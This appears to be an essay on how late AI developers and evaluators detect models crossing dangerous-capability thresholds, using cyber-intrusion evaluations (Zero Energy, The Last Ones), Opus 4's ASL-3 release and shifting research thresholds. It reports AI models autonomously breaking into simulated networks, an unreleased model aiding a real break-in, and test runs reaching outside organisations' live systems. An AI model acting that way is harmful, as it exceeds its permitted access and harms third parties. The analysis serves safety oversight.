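The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives outside evidence on the same threshold. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In the Institute's earlier networks, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route.

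| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The models worked without human help, without internet access and with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and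 had automated defences, but it had no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users.

These conditions limit how far the result applies to a real attack. They don't explain the difference between the models, since Sol failed on the same network. The Institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompting, so its failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes.

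Eleven successes in eleven runs are strong evidence that Astra succeeds reliably on this network. A model that succeeded 76% of the time would have only a 5% chance of doing as well. But all eleven runs repeated one task, so they cannot show how Astra would do on a different hardened network.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, covers more varied tasks and shows a less complete advance. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. On a separate Irregular test of start-to-finish attacks, the average score rose from 27% to 59%. If a company had set its threshold at 50% on that test and tested only finished models, it would have seen one model score 23 points below the threshold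 and the next score 9 points above it.

The Institute believes its result supports the Critical rating, in particular the criterion that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. It published the result on 1 December, 116 days after OpenAI's first determination. A government that waited for this confirmation would have been almost four months behind the company, which corresponds to 11 points in the standard example.

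Running the test took little of that time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Designing, building and securing the network took five months. In the standard example, effective compute grows 2.6x in that time. The Institute had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used on them. If an evaluator starts building a harder test only once models pass the old one, the building time adds to the lag.

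### Mythos Preview and the seven-month lead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The model was the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack. The AI Security Institute found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

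Three successes in ten attempts give a wide 95% interval, from 11% to 60%. If the threshold were a 50% success rate on this network, a company that required proof of safety would have given a signal, while one that required proof of danger would not.

The best public estimate of how surprising Mythos Preview was came on 11 June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

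The seven-month figure is a forecasting error, not a detection lag, because the estimate includes neither a threshold nor the date the model crossed one. It does show how large an error a safety buffer may need to cover.

Suppose a developer in the standard example tests at every 4x increase and sizes its buffer from the trend. In the worst case, a model has already used a full 4x interval of the buffer when an unexpected gain occurs. The table shows the model's position at the next test, before allowing for noise, better elicitation or response time.

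| Lead over the trend | Extra gain | With a 6x buffer | With an 18x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 points, 1.8x | 2 points past the threshold | 13 points below |
| 7 months | 19 points, 3.8x | 14 points past | 2 points below |
| 13 months | 36 points, 12x | 30 points past | 14 points past |

Anthropic's first published buffer, 6x, would have been too small in all three cases. An 18x buffer would have been large enough at Epoch AI's central estimate, but with only 2 points left for the response. The calculation assumes that the whole lead appeared between two tests. If the lead built up over several models, a developer that kept testing could have shortened the intervals between tests.

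The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling: every 8 months as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Over six months, the first rate gives growth of 1.7x and the second 2.4x. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. A developer that had recalculated its buffer in February would have made it larger, but still too small for models that appeared within a few months.

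The timing of the test within development also mattered. Some outside evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic shared in April was much stronger. If the early checkpoint was three months ahead of the trend and the April version seven, a developer that tested only the checkpoint would have missed the equivalent of four months of progress, or 11 points in the standard example. Epoch AI gives no date for the checkpoint, so its figures cannot show how quickly the model improved.

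Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which made the gap between them hard to see. The gap became clear only on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench. An outside observer relying on the public scores available in April could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

The model's lead also depends on which skill is measured. The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found the advance in discovering flaws much less clear. Organisations reported far more serious flaws after April, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of model credits into the search. On curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model might not have crossed a threshold for discovering flaws early.

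### Claude Opus 4 and a crossing that nobody confirmed

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it then called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Unlike with every earlier model, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was past the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its policy called for the protections in that case, even though Anthropic had not established that the model was past the threshold.

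Anthropic made the determination and announced its response before releasing Opus 4, so no customer used the model under the weaker safeguards. The public dates do not show how long staff had used it by then.

The previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February 2025 with the ordinary safeguards. If it was correctly judged to be below the threshold, and no version of Opus 4 had crossed the threshold by then, the lag was at most about three months, or 8 points in the standard example. The lag may also have been negative, since a rule that requires proof of safety tends to trigger early, and Opus 4 may never have reached the threshold.

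More testing did not settle the question. Anthropic kept the protections anyway, so it had little practical reason to work out when the crossing had happened. This was a good result for safety, but it is nearly useless as a measurement of detection lag, because detection could have come anywhere from several months early to three months late.

### A threshold that moved

The definition of the threshold for automated AI research changed along with the models. In 2025, Anthropic defined the lower of its two research thresholds by an entry-level researcher's job. By July 2026, it defined the threshold by a doubling in the speed of progress.

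The change from the 2025 definition to the 2026 one can turn a crossing into a non-crossing even if the models stay the same. If AI doubles the output of a company's researchers while new advances become twice as hard to find, progress stays at its old speed. The models may be doing most of a junior researcher's job, which comes close to the 2025 definition, but they would not meet the 2026 test of the speed of progress.

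The determination that Zinner reported in November 2026 was based on models that Anthropic expected to build. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration starting in October 2025. If that acceleration met the definition from its first month, the determination came 13 months late. But at the low end of METR's interval, the acceleration was only 1.3 times, so no doubling had happened yet. A determination based on expected models could come before the doubling, and if the doubling comes in 2027, the lag is negative.

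METR's comparison also differs from Anthropic's, which partly uses as its baseline the fastest rate sustained over at least three earlier generations of models. That baseline can rise over time. If progress sped up by 40%, stayed there for three generations, and then sped up by another 40%, it would be almost twice as fast as at the start but only 1.4 times the fastest sustained rate. A gradual acceleration could therefore go on for years without meeting this part of the test.

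A developer can still measure lag against a moving threshold if it keeps the old definition and calculates a lag for each version. In the standard example, a model passes 50%, the developer then raises the threshold to 60%, and it announces a crossing five months after the model passed 50%. The lag is 5 months by the old definition and 1.4 months by the new one. If the developer publishes only the second figure, its detection seems to have improved when only the threshold has changed. The higher threshold may well be better, but readers need both figures to tell whether the lag is shorter because detection was faster or because the threshold moved.

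When the definition of a threshold changes, a developer can compare the same score with both the old and new thresholds. This is harder for Anthropic's research threshold, because a survey about an entry-level job cannot be converted into a rate of progress. Anthropic would have to keep collecting both kinds of evidence through at least one change of definition.

### An evaluation that ran three days late

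In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days behind schedule. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk. The table compares that delay with other intervals from the cases, converted at the standard rate of growth.

| Interval | Length | Points at standard growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluation | 3 days | 0.3 |
| Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" | 25 days | 2.3 |
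| Mythos Preview: from announcement to Epoch AI's estimate | 65 days | 5.9 |
| Astra: from first determination to the UK Institute's result | 116 days | 10.6 |
| Mythos Preview: lead over the trend | 7 months | 19.4 |

The late evaluation is the only breach of a testing schedule in the table, and its interval is by far the shortest. Anthropic could report the exact delay because the schedule set a due date. The disclosure was still useful, because a company that reports small breaches is easier to trust about large ones. But a model tested on time under the three-month rule then in force could still have gained 8 points between tests, about thirty times as much as it could gain in the extra three days.

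### Crossings missing from the record

All four cases are on record because someone noticed a possible crossing. A model that passed a threshold without anyone noticing would have no determination date or response, so it could not appear in the first table. The average lag in known cases is therefore a poor guide to the average lag in all cases.

The Hugging Face attack shows how such a gap could arise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and that an unreleased model, which the company has not named, played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since deactivated that model. OpenAI says Astra is the first model it has designated Critical, so the unnamed model never received that rating. The unnamed model may have been below the threshold, or it may have crossed the threshold without OpenAI determining that it had. Public evidence does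 not show which.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. The cause was a test environment that wrongly had internet access. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the Hugging Face attack prompted the review. These were security failures, not threshold crossings, but Anthropic learned of them only because of another company's incident.

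Recent crossings also make the average lag look shorter than it is, because the slower detections have not happened yet. Suppose the true lag is equally likely to be any whole number of months from 1 to 12, for an average of 6.5 months. Among models that crossed four months ago, developers would so far have detected only the one-third with lags of 1 to 4 months, which average 2.5 months. An estimate based on those cases would make detection look more than twice as fast as it is. This bias could affect all the cases from 2026.

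Small crossings are also easier to miss than large ones. Under the proof-of-danger rule, a 50-task test usually misses a model 5 points past the threshold but usually catches one 20 points past it. A list of detected crossings will therefore overrepresent large jumps, like those of Mythos Preview and Astra, relative to models that passed a threshold by a few points and stayed near it.

Running new tests on old models can recover some of the missing cases. The UK Institute did this when it included GPT-5.6 Sol in the Zero Energy test. If Sol had broken in, that would have been evidence that OpenAI had missed an earlier crossing. Sol's failure gives some support to the High rating, though the test limited its time and tokens.

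The same method could narrow down the date of a known crossing. Suppose OpenAI had kept 16 weekly checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, and that once a checkpoint could break into Zero Energy, all later ones could too. By testing the middle checkpoint and halving the remaining range each time, the company would find the first successful one in four rounds. At Astra's median cost per run, twelve runs per round would cost about $21,000 in total, though failed runs might cost more. This would date one dangerous skill on one network to within a week, which is more precise than anything in the public record for the four cases.
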